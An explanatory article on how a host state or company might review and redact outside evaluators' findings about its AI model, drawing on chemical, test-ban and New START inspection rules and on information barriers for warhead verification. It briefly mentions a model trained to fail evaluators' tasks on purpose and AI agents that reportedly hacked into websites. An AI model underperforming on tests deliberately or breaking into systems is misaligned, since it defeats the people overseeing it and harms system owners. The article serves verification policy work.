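# Host Review and Redaction of Evaluators' Findings Before They Leave a Secure Site

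## What an evaluator could carry out of a secure site, and why hosts want to check it

In host review, a state or company checks what outside examiners have learned about one of its AI models before they take those findings home. The examiners test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. They work on the host's premises and report to people who never saw the model. In return for letting them in, the host keeps some say over the report. Arms inspectors and auditors have worked on similar terms for decades. In AI, the practice exists mainly between companies and the testers they invite, and it remains largely an idea between governments.

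The *host* is the state or company where the test takes place. The *evaluator* is the outside examiner the host admits, who may come from a government laboratory, a public institute or a non-profit. The *evaluator's government* will rely on the result at home, for instance when it decides whether to sign a treaty or stay in one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check one another's promises about AI, calls the state being checked the Prover and the state checking it the Verifier. The Prover tries to show that it is keeping an agreement, and the Verifier draws what conclusions it can from all the information it has. Some agreements put each state in both roles at once, so a state that heavily redacts foreign experts' reports should expect the same treatment when it sends its own experts abroad.

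More than one office in the evaluator's government may also need to read the findings. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), a briefing on the talks between the United States and China, argues that neither government yet has an institution with both the technical skill to evaluate models and authority over national security. The officials who can understand a technical record may therefore not be the ones who decide how to respond to it. Each extra office that receives the findings is another place from which the host's secrets could leak.

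### Why one government would want to test another's model

A government can use satellites and spies to estimate how much another state is investing in chips and electricity. As Harack and colleagues point out, these methods are of limited use for learning what the chips compute. A state that wants to know what a foreign model can do therefore needs the other side's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries may want to evaluate each other's models to make sure that progress is slow or to confirm a claim about a particular model.

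Accidents are another reason. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote after the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. LaRoche wrote that if something similar hit sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack. A government that had already tested the model would at least know whether such an accident was plausible.

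Talks between the United States and China have not got that far. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in September 2026, within the two countries' regular trade consultations. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange does not require either country to let the other's experts into a laboratory.

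The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, but it is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place. None of these accounts, the latest dated 28 November 2026, mentions a test of one state's model by the other's experts with published rules on what they may report.

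### Why the test takes place on the host's premises

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. If a host sent an unreleased model abroad for testing, the borrower could keep a copy and the host would have no way to tell.

An alternative to a visit is remote access, in which the experts stay at home and send questions over a network, much as a company's paying customers do, while the weights stay where they are. But the experts then cannot know which model is answering, and a host with something to hide could connect them to a weaker one. Scher and Thiergart list this first among three difficulties: making sure that the evaluators test the correct model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and having tests that work at all. A visit helps with the first because experts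 on site can watch the host's staff load the model and can question the engineers who built it, although at some point they still have to trust what the host's machines display.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. Their test tasks show what their country's specialists consider dangerous and how well they can measure it. A host that learned the tasks could also train its next model to fail them on purpose. If evaluators work on the host's machines, the host can record every keystroke.

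A neutral site would suit everyone better, and both studies propose a data centre that all parties have checked and trust. Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order". Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Until then, a government that wants to examine another's unreleased model closely has to send people, and the host will want to know what they take home.

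### Four experts, five days

Suppose country A has built a model but not yet released it. Country B sends four experts for five days to a secure site in country A, where they can test the model and read records but cannot freely copy or transmit anything. In the test, the model has to break into a practice network that A's staff have set up and reach a marked file. The two governments have agreed beforehand that a model which succeeds in at least half of its attempts is over the limit.

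By the last day the experts have four things that they would like to tell people at home:

- a score of 3 successes in 10 attempts;
- the transcripts, which are the full record of each attempt, with every command that the model typed and every reply it got;
- a weakness in A's test environment, a badly closed connection through which the model could have reached the site's other machines;
- a guess about the model's design, which one of the experts made from the speed of its answers.

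The score is weaker evidence than it looks, though it seems the plainest of the four. A model whose true success rate was exactly one half would still succeed three times or fewer in ten attempts about one time in six. (Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 possible outcomes, and 176 of them have three heads or fewer.) B's government will therefore want to know how the seven failures came about, which only the transcripts can show. If the model was one command short of the file in four of them, 3 out of 10 is not very reassuring, and if the practice network crashed in four of them, those attempts should not count.

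The guess about design needs some explanation, because it is surprising that anyone can learn about a model's insides by timing it. A model of the usual kind writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. For each token, the chips have to read from memory all the weights that the model uses, and the memory has a known top speed. So:

weights read per token (in bytes) ≤ memory speed (bytes per second) ÷ tokens per second

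Suppose the expert recognises the chips and works out that together they can read 20 trillion bytes a second. The model writes 50 tokens a second when nobody else is using it, so each token can involve at most 400 billion bytes. If each weight takes up one byte, the model uses at most about 400 billion weights per token. This estimate is rough. The whole file could be much bigger, because many models use only part of their weights for any one token, and the calculation fails if the host uses a shortcut that produces several tokens in one pass. A rival laboratory would still like to have the number, and the expert could get it just by recognising the chips and timing the output.

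### Three gates

Whatever the experts learn has to pass three gates, and it is easy to run them together.

The first gate is access, meaning what the evaluator may see. A decides whether the experts can talk to the model freely or only run an agreed list of tasks, whether the model's safeguards are on or off, and whether the experts can read the transcripts or only see a score. Anything A withholds here cannot leak later, so a nervous host will want to narrow this gate. But narrowing it makes the test worse. If A had shown the experts only the score, they could never have found out what caused the seven failures.

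The second gate is reporting, which governs what the evaluator may tell its own government. Host review mostly happens at this gate, under procedures that vary a good deal. A can search bags, hold back notebooks and go through a draft line by line, but it cannot search the four experts' memories. For what they remember, A depends on promises and on B's willingness to enforce them.

The third gate is publication, which covers what anyone may tell the rest of the world. Readers include allies, rival companies and criminals, and nobody can take a published finding back.

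The second and third gates involve different interests. When the experts report to their own government, A worries about B. When findings are published, A and B both worry about everyone else, and B may be as keen as A to keep a working attack off the internet. An agreement that only calls the findings "confidential unless both sides consent" doesn't specify which gate it covers. If it covers only publication, it is a sensible rule that most governments could accept. If it also covers reporting, A could forbid B's experts to tell their own ministers that a model is over the limit, and B would gain very little from the visit. A promise of "full access" has a similar defect, because it covers the first gate but leaves the other two open to dispute.

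### What the host wants to keep

The weights are the most valuable thing on the site and probably the easiest to guard during a visit. The experts need to use the model but don't need the weights file, and no written report is large enough to smuggle it out.

Training methods are harder to protect. They include the choice and preparation of data, the order of the training steps and the tricks that save computing time. A competitor who knows them can get more out of its own chips. They leak in fragments, such as an engineer's remark over lunch or a file name in a log. Transcripts also reveal some of this, because they show how the model approaches a problem. A competitor with enough transcripts could train its own model to imitate the host's, though ten would not help much.

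Unreleased capabilities are harder to keep secret than weights. What A's model can do, before anyone outside A knows it, may matter to A's armed forces or to its companies' plans, but it is also what B's experts came to measure. A can let the experts do their whole job without revealing the weights, whereas a complete answer about a capability reveals the capability. Harack and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness a state needs to prove its compliance is thought to make it less secure. They treat this as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they examine, and they assume, deliberately pessimistically, that future treaties might have to cover even sensitive military and intelligence uses of AI.

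The host's last category is security weaknesses, both in the site and in the model. Weaknesses in the model include any phrasing that reliably gets it to drop its refusals.

Besides the host's own secrets, evaluators could carry out details that neither side wants spread, such as a working sequence of commands for attacking software that hospitals in both countries run. A and B agree that these details should not be published, but they may well disagree about reporting them to B's government, which could want the sequence to repair its own hospitals or to attack someone else's. A has to plan for both uses.

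| Item | Why B's government wants it | What A risks |
|---|---|---|
| Score, 3 of 10 | To compare the model with the agreed limit | B learns how far an unreleased model has come |
| Transcripts | To judge whether the attempts were fair and how near the failures came | Hints about training, and attack steps that others could reuse |
| Weakness in the test environment | To judge whether A can contain its own model | A way into the site |
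| Guess about the design | Little, as far as the limit goes | Part of the recipe, in the hands of a competitor |

Host and evaluator could settle the last row quickly, because the guess has no bearing on the limit and B's experts lose nothing by leaving it out of their report (though they will still remember it). The weakness is much more difficult. A can say that a foreign intelligence service could use the badly closed connection, while B's experts can say it is the most worrying thing they saw all week, because a model that is good at breaking into networks was one step away from a real network, and both are right. A host that was only embarrassed by the finding would give the same reason as A for removing it.

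## Who decides what may be reported

When A's security staff and B's experts disagree about the badly closed connection, somebody has to decide what goes into the experts' report. The usual arrangement is pre-clearance, under which findings may leave the site only after the host has reviewed them. This involves at least seven decisions: what the evaluators hand over, who reads it, on what grounds the reader may object, how long the reader may take, how the two sides negotiate wording, who settles a dispute, and what happens if the host never answers. A host can make concessions on six of these and still use the seventh to regain full control over what is reported.

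Negotiators writing such a procedure for AI models would probably start from arms control, where three treaties are especially useful.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997 (UK government, 2016), bans chemical weapons. Its members open their chemical plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose permanent staff form the Technical Secretariat. Most inspections are routine, but a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of a particular site, which is closer to the case of A and B. No member had demanded one by 2021, so the rules for challenge inspections had not been tested in a real dispute by then.

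The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The treaty booklet of the CTBTO (2023), the organisation set up to run the treaty, contains detailed rules for inspecting the site of a suspected test.

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, and each country's own officers inspected the other's bases. It took effect in February 2011, and the two countries extended it for five years in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). It expired in February 2026, while the Chemical Weapons Convention is still in force.

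### What the inspectors hand over, and who reads it

Chemical inspectors give the host their findings twice. Under the general rules in Part II of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the team must meet the host's representatives and the people responsible for the site within 24 hours of finishing. It gives them its preliminary findings in writing, in a standard format, with a list of every sample, copied document and other item it plans to take away. The team leader signs this document and the host's representative countersigns it. Within ten days the team writes a final report, which the host receives at once and may comment on. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which deals with the inspectors there, likewise describes receiving a signed copy of the findings at the plant and the final report within ten days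 for comment.

The countersignature shows only that the host's representative has seen the document. If it meant agreement, he could hold up the findings by refusing to sign. Signing also benefits the host, because once both sides hold a signed copy, the inspectors' superiors cannot easily make the findings more severe. A might value that if B's ministers would prefer a more alarming score than 3 out of 10.

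A host usually does better if the evaluators have to submit their draft before they leave, because it still has access to their notebooks and they are short of time. The evaluators would rather write at home, where they have their own files and colleagues to check their reasoning. The convention compromises by providing for a short factual document on site and a fuller one later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors' records and correspondence the same protection as a diplomat's, and inspectors may write to headquarters in code. The host reads the findings that the team chooses to submit and can ask for copies of the data gathered about its plant, but it cannot go through the inspectors' notebooks. If A wants to go through the notebooks of B's experts, it is asking for more than any government gets when inspectors visit its chemical plants.

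In return, the inspectors accept limits on what they write down and whom they tell. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* bars them from recording information they come across by accident that has no bearing on compliance. They may not pass what they learn to any government except through the Secretariat's own channels, and their duty of secrecy continues after they leave the job. On a challenge inspection, no national of the accusing or the accused country may join the team, so the full findings go first to an organisation that works for neither side.

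The invented example has no neutral reviewer. B's four experts work for B, so B learns whatever they tell their office. If the reviewer has to come from A, the two governments can still argue about which official it should be. A needs someone who can recognise a secret, and B would like someone with no stake in the model's score. The site's security officer fits both descriptions better than the head of the laboratory that built the model.

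### Grounds for an objection

The treaties give the host narrow grounds to object. In a challenge inspection, under Part X of the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the host may identify information in the draft final report that is "not related to chemical weapons" and that should stay within the Secretariat because it is confidential. Both conditions must hold, so confidential information that bears on chemical weapons remains in the report. The Test-Ban Treaty similarly lets the host identify information that it believes is unrelated to the purpose of the inspection and should not be circulated.

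An open-ended ground such as "national security" would suit the host much better than a narrow one, because nearly anything at a secure site touches on it and an outsider can seldom prove otherwise. Both treaties let the host protect national security, but only by limiting what inspectors may see, and they forbid using this right to hide a violation. This ban is hard to enforce by itself, since a host that is hiding a violation is unlikely to admit it. But it does prevent an inspected government from openly citing security as a reason to keep a violation secret.

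A relevance test, which lets the host withhold only what inspectors don't need, works well for a chemical plant because the secret and the crime are usually different things. A company that makes dyes wants to protect its recipe and its customer list, and an inspector looking for nerve agents needs neither. With an AI model, the secret can be the capability under test, and then a relevance test never lets the host withhold it. This helps the evaluators, but it also gives the host a reason to refuse the whole visit unless they accept a less detailed answer.

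A relevance test also depends on how the two governments described the purpose of the inspection. If the agreement covers only whether the model succeeds in half of its attempts, the badly closed connection is irrelevant and A can ask to remove it from the report. If the agreement covers whether A can contain its models, the connection becomes the main finding. B should settle the wording before the experts travel, because a host that already knows about a weak spot will want the narrower version.

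### Deadlines, and what silence means

Under the Test-Ban Treaty, the host gets 48 hours to comment on a draft report. That is little time for an inspection that can last 130 days with its extension, according to *On-Site Inspections*, the American analysis of the treaty's protocol. The rules for chemical weapons inspections allow more time. A challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The host sees the draft final report within 20 days and the final version is due within 30, which leaves about ten days for the host to object and the Secretariat to rule on the objections.

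A short limit on the host's review time generally helps the evaluator. Findings about AI models go out of date quickly, and a host that spends three months reviewing a draft may have trained a stronger model by the time it finishes. But a reviewer who has only two days to read ten long transcripts, and who will be in trouble if a secret gets out, will object to all of them. A limit that grows with the amount of material, up to a maximum, would be fairer to both sides.

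What happens when the deadline passes without an answer matters even more. Under both treaties, the host may comment and the organisation takes account of whatever it receives, but the next step towards the report is due whether or not the host has commented. Suppose that A and B's agreement instead read "no finding may leave without the host's written approval". A could then block a report by not answering, without ever giving a reason or admitting that it was blocking anything. It could blame an official's absence, and B's experts could complain only of a delay.

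A host may reasonably object that it might fail to reply by accident, and that a secret released through a clerical error cannot be taken back. One answer is to release only a minimum if the host does not reply, perhaps the score and one sentence on how the host cooperated, and to hold the rest until a named official responds. Neither treaty works this way, though the chemical weapons treaty comes close by separating a general report from a detailed appendix.

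### Bargaining over wording

Most disagreements over a draft are probably about how to phrase something rather than whether to mention it. The OPCW's confidentiality rules require that the information in a report be put, if necessary, into a "less sensitive" form before it leaves the Secretariat and the inspected country. B's experts could report that a connection in A's test environment would have let the model reach other machines, without identifying the connection or the machines. B would still learn about the weakness, but a reader could not use the sentence to break in.

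Hosts tend to gain from long bargaining even when each change is small. "The model failed seven times" can become "the model did not complete the task in most attempts" and then "results were mixed", and a tired team may accept both changes. The treaties contain two protections against this. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues may attach their own observations to the report, so the team does not have to settle on the blandest wording that everyone can accept. Under both the general chemical rules and the Test-Ban Treaty, the organisation also annexes the host's comments to the report, so a host that thinks a finding is unfair can explain why at length without having it removed.

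If the host and the inspectors still disagree, the organisation that sent the inspectors decides. For a challenge inspection, the Secretariat considers the host's proposed changes and, using its own discretion, adopts them "wherever possible". The Test-Ban rule is slightly more favourable to the host. The treaty organisation's Director-General must also incorporate the host's proposals wherever possible, but the clause doesn't mention discretion. For routine chemical inspections, Part II gives the host no right to propose deletions, so the host can only comment.

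A host might also lose less by this than it seems, because the deletion concerns circulation to other members, and the Secretariat already has the information. In a challenge inspection the accusing government may have it too, since it can send an observer. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the team must keep the observer informed of its findings, and the observer may contact his or her own embassy at any time. The accusing government also receives a preliminary report soon after the team returns, well before the host can propose deletions from the final draft. So if the host asks on day 20 to delete a line, that may keep the information from some 190 other governments, but the accusing government, which the host fears most, may have had it for weeks.

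The chemical inspection precedent gives only limited support for a right of review in AI. Hosts may edit the final text of inspectors' reports, but the most interested government has other ways to learn what the inspectors found. An AI agreement that let the host veto everything another government's experts tell that government would go far beyond this precedent.

### Managed access

The host has much more power over what the inspectors see. Under managed access, the host and inspectors negotiate, place by place, how the team may look at a sensitive site. The convention's challenge rules allow the host to remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether a banned chemical is present. The host may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them, and in exceptional cases it may let in only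 one inspector.

The Test-Ban Treaty goes further and gives the host the final decision on any access. The host can declare up to 50 square kilometres of restricted sites, none larger than 4 square kilometres. An inspection area can cover at most 1,000 square kilometres, so a host can close off 5 per cent of the largest possible area, and a larger share of a smaller one. The inspectors may work up to the edge of a restricted site. To get in, they have to convince the host that they can't do the necessary work from outside.

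These powers come with obligations. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by some other means that it is keeping the treaty, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look through a doorway. In a challenge inspection report, the inspectors must assess how much access they had and whether it was enough for their task. The OPCW (2016) template for final inspection reports also has separate headings for uncertainties and for the host's cooperation. Governments that read the report therefore learn that access was restricted, even if they don't learn what the inspectors were kept from seeing.

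At a chemical plant, the host's staff take the photographs that inspectors request, the inspectors check that each one shows what they asked for, and each side keeps a copy. The Test-Ban rules give the host more control. It may examine every photograph and measurement and withhold any picture, or part of one, that shows a sensitive site unrelated to the inspection. It may also keep the originals under joint seal on its own territory, an arrangement that would suit transcripts too. The power to withhold pictures is the only case in which a treaty lets the host remove evidence by its own decision, and the clause names nobody who can check on the spot whether the withheld material is unrelated to the inspection.

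New START relied almost entirely on managed access. Its inspection rules were in a protocol that the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (2010) calls an integral part of the treaty, so they were as binding as the limits on missiles. Before the inspectors left, their leader and a representative of the host signed a factual report of the inspection. The host's escorts took any photographs the inspectors needed. There was no neutral secretariat to withhold parts of a report, and the inspectors were serving officers of the other nuclear power. Each host therefore had to assume that the rival government would learn everything they saw, and had to decide beforehand what they could see. Of the three treaties, New START is the closest to B's visit.

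### The four findings under each treaty

Suppose A and B had copied one of these treaties and replaced "chemical weapons" or "nuclear explosion" with "the agreed limit on breaking into networks". Here is what would then happen to the experts' four findings.

| Finding | Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Test-Ban Treaty | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 3 of 10 | Stays in; A has no ground to object | Stays in; A may add comments | Goes into the signed report |
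| Transcripts | Secretariat keeps the detail in an appendix | A examines them first and may keep back unrelated parts | A's escorts copy the parts that B's experts request |
| Weakness in the test environment | A may propose deletion; Secretariat decides | A may propose deletion; Director-General decides | Experts tell B at home, whatever the signed report contains |
| Guess about the design | Experts should not write it down | Experts should not write it down | Experts tell B at home |
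| Last word | Secretariat on the text | Director-General on the text; A on access and photographs | A on access; nobody on what the experts remember |

No treaty lets a host remove the fact that the inspectors came to establish, so the score stays in the report in every case. A could still attach a note saying that the practice network crashed twice, and B should want to read it.

The treaties differ most on the transcripts, and these entries need some caution because none of the negotiators had anything like a transcript in mind. The Test-Ban entry treats transcripts as photographs, which seems the closest match because both are detailed records that capture more than their maker was looking for. On that reading, A could withhold the parts that show its training tricks, and it alone would decide whether those parts explained the seven failures. Under the chemical rules, the explanation would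 be in an appendix that B's government could not freely read, so B would have to rely on the Secretariat's summary. I don't think either result is satisfactory for B, and New START's is better only if A agrees to copy the passages that matter.

A neutral umpire would be most useful for the finding about the weakness, because someone at the Secretariat could read the description of the connection and suggest a vaguer sentence that keeps the warning. An arrangement between only A and B has no such person. The chemical and Test-Ban rules both forbid inspectors to document information clearly unrelated to their task, so an honest team would leave out the guess about the design before A saw a draft.

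### Two reviewers inside one host

In practice A would probably be two parties, the company that owns the model and the state. The company's lawyers would read the draft for trade secrets, much as companies already redact outside testers' reports. Officials would then check it against the laws on state secrets and exports. Each reviewer can only remove material, and the two have different concerns. The company will want to remove the guess about the design but may be happy to advertise a strong score. The state may care little about the design but a great deal about keeping a rival from learning how well the model breaks into networks. If the draft comes back with gaps, B cannot tell which of the two made them, or why.

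Inspections of chemical plants have dealt with this for years, because most of the plants are private. In the United States, a government "Host Team", defined in *15 C.F.R. Part 710*, accompanies the inspectors. The people responsible for the plant attend the closing meeting, but the host government's representative countersigns the findings, and only the government can propose a deletion. A company with a concern has to persuade its own government, and the inspectors deal with one counterpart and one deadline. B would benefit from the same rule. A's company might too, since A's government would have to defend the company's trade secrets.

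National law makes the second review harder to shorten. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. Release includes conversation, as well as letting the person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology. If American law applied to A's site, the legal question would arise when B's experts met the engineers, and a review of their draft five days later would come too late. A licence decision can take up to 90 days, or longer if the agencies disagree and refer it to the president, while the Test-Ban Treaty gives a host 48 hours to comment.

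Applying those regulations to the four findings involves some guesswork, because nobody wrote them with visiting model evaluators in mind. They control information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A bare score probably falls outside them, because nobody could learn from it how to build anything. The guess about the design is more borderline, and transcripts might contain attack techniques that the rules on intrusion software cover. Published information is mostly exempt, so A's company could put a finding on its website without a licence but still need one to discuss it privately with B's experts. American secrecy law is narrower, since the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A company's own test results would not usually qualify, but results from a test that the government designed might.

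Chinese law would leave A's company with less certainty. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data and applies when a Chinese organisation provides controlled items to foreigners, so a visit inside China can count as an export there too. It also forbids anyone to send abroad information related to export control if doing so might endanger national security or interests. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the fields that can contain secrets, and secrecy administration officials decide unclear cases. A company that isn't sure whether a transcript is a secret would therefore be wise to withhold it until they decide. Secrecy was also central to a long dispute over American access to Chinese companies' audit papers.

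A deadline in an agreement between A and B does not by itself bind a licensing office or a secrecy bureau, and an official who breaks criminal law to meet the deadline may go to prison. Before the experts travel, A's government would have to obtain approvals for the kinds of findings the agreement lists. It would also have to accept that a late answer from any of its offices counts as a late answer from A.

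## Pass/fail results and information barriers

A's secrecy officials would have much less to read if both governments knew, before the experts travelled, exactly what could leave the site. If the agreement allowed only two messages, "under the limit" and "over the limit", nobody would have to review a draft, because the governments would already have approved both. A could not wear the experts down over wording or leave their report unanswered.

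A pass/fail output is a single yes-or-no answer to a question that both sides agreed beforehand. An aggregate output reveals a little more, because the experts take home a total or an average, such as 3 successes in 10, without the individual results. With both kinds, the two sides bargain over the question instead of the report. The host has probably tested its model before anyone arrives and may know which question would produce the answer it wants. The visiting side has to spot this before the visit, since its experts can't ask for more detail afterwards.

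A also needs a way to hold the experts to the agreement. If they watch all ten attempts and report one word, A still has to trust them not to reveal anything else they saw. The alternative is a machine that takes in the secret material and shows the experts only the answer. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on such machines since the 1990s.

### Green light, red light

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads. Inspectors have to confirm that the object in a closed container is a real warhead, since the owner could hand over a dummy and keep the weapon. But the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals its design, so the owner will not let the inspectors see the readings.

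The usual solution is an information barrier. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information*, define it as the hardware, software and procedures that separate a classified data collection system from an unclassified display. A typical system, of the sort described by MacArthur, in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, works in four steps:

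1. A detector inside a closed cabinet measures the radiation from the container.
2. A computer in the same cabinet works out secret quantities from the measurement, such as the mass of plutonium.
3. The computer compares each quantity with a threshold that both sides know.
4. A lamp on the outside turns green if the object matches what the owner declared, and red if it doesn't.

One system of this kind, the AVNG, checks whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of its isotopes is below a threshold, and whether its mass is above another. If the mass threshold were 2 kilograms and the object held 3.5, the inspectors would learn only that it held more than 2. They can gain confidence in the pass/fail lamp by first watching the machine measure ordinary plutonium with all its screens on, since the screens are turned off only for the secret object.

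A machine can compare the object's whole radiation pattern with a template, the pattern of a reference warhead, instead of checking a few properties. Specialists generally consider templates more robust, according to Princeton researchers writing in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop on nuclear materials. A short fixed list of properties may make cheating easier, because the owner knows exactly what a dummy has to imitate. A template need not be very detailed. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system called TRIS that identifies warhead components from just 16 numbers. The Pantex plant in Texas has used TRIS's predecessor since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium parts in closed containers.

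At Pantex, though, the Americans are checking their own plutonium. In a treaty inspection, a rival has to believe the lamp.

### Why both sides want to touch the machine last

An information barrier must not release secrets to the inspectors, but it must give them confidence that the pass/fail lamp reflects what is in the container. The host checks the first requirement through certification, and the inspectors check the second through authentication.

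Certification covers more than the lamp, because a cable could carry a faint signal out of the cabinet and an error message could also leak information. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, notes that the time a measurement takes can also reveal information, because a strong radiation source gives the machine enough data sooner. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues add that inspectors' film badges, which record their radiation dose, could serve as uncontrolled detectors.

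Authentication is harder, because the cabinet that hides the warhead's secrets would also hide a way to cheat. Tolk's example is a "hidden switch" that makes the machine work correctly in every test but give a false answer when it measures the real object, so performance testing can't rule it out. The inspectors would like to take the machine apart after use, but the host won't let them because it has held secret data. Both sides therefore want to be the last to examine it before use, but only one can be.

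MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose random selection as a way around this. The two sides design the machine together and share as much of the building and testing as they can, and the host then certifies several identical copies. The inspectors pick one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home and dismantle. If the host rigged one copy out of ten, the inspectors would be at least as likely to take it home as to use it. If it rigged all ten, they would certainly take home a rigged one, but they would still have to find the tampering in their laboratory, and some tampering is very small. The Princeton researchers in the INMM proceedings describe changes made to a chip's chemistry during manufacture that nobody could reliably detect at the time.

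*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer design from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, in which neither the host nor the inspectors have to trust a complete machine built by the other. The machine has a "red" side, which handles the secret measurements, and a "black" side, which shows the result. The host supplies the red hardware, so it knows that the circuits contain no hidden transmitter. The inspectors supply the firmware, the built-in program that turns the measurement into an answer, so they know how the machine reaches its verdict. Each party also brings its own black side and reads the result on equipment it trusts. The host still has to make sure that the inspectors' program doesn't smuggle data out in the result, and the inspectors have to consider whether the host's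 circuits run their program faithfully.

### Marbles and bubbles

The Princeton group went further and tried to avoid measuring the secret at all. They borrowed an idea from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

In one illustration, Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number, without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 40. Alice secretly puts 60 marbles in each of two buckets, to bring each total to 100. Bob chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts both buckets and finds 100 in each. Alice would have made the totals 100 whatever number the cups held, so Bob learns nothing about that number.

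If Alice is cheating and her cups hold 40 and 55, she can prepare buckets of 60 and 45, but Bob might pour the cup of 40 into the bucket of 45 and get 85. He has an even chance of catching her each time, so if they play five times, his chance of catching her at least once is about 97 per cent.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) did this with neutrons. The detectors are vials of droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. An unobstructed neutron beam would produce about 1,200 bubbles in each vial. A dense object absorbs some of the neutrons, so if the part of a warhead in front of one vial let through only enough for 700 bubbles, the host would load that vial with 500 beforehand. After the exposure, the inspector counts about 1,200 bubbles in every vial. The host loads the vials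 alone, but the inspector randomly chooses which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under inspection.

Even the random variation in the counts reveals no information. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average, and the sum of two such counts is also Poisson. The total therefore varies like a single count averaging 1,200, however it is split between loading and exposure.

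A host could present nine dummies beside one real reference warhead, with nine sets of vials to match the dummies and one to match the reference. It would escape if the inspector happened to give the one honest set to the reference, which is a one-in-ten chance, or if the detectors missed the mismatch. In general, with n objects including the reference and a chance β of missing a mismatch, Philippe and colleagues put the host's chance of escape at no more than:

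1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and β at 10 per cent, that comes to 19 per cent, and repeated tests bring it down.

In their experiment, cubes of aluminium and steel under a black hood stood in for warheads. The beam hit them from one direction at one energy, and seven vials recorded the result. The team exposed one arrangement identical to the reference and four altered ones ten times each, and could confirm matching objects and distinguish those that differed significantly. When an object doesn't match the reference, the picture is no longer flat and may show secret details. This discourages cheating, but an honest host that mixed up its vials would also give away part of its design.

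### What laboratories have built

Several information barriers have been built. American officials used one called CIVET to verify warheads and components during exercises and demonstrations, according to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021), Princeton researchers present a cheap prototype meant for comparing different approaches, not for inspecting real weapons.

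The most recent device uses no computers. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, send neutrons of many speeds through an object and time their arrival. Each type of uranium absorbs neutrons of particular speeds, so fewer arrive at the corresponding times. A full record of arrival times would reveal a great deal about a warhead, so their circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive within two short periods, which treaty partners would choose in advance. The circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, which an inspector can X-ray or cut open, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. A modern chip has millions of parts too small to examine this way.

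The team used plates of highly enriched uranium as the genuine object and depleted uranium as the hoax, and could tell them apart by the counts. They also put a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam so that the counts alone would not reveal the object's properties. But they did not work out a full certification procedure or address the detector, the cables or the power supply, and someone could still swap a part during shipping.

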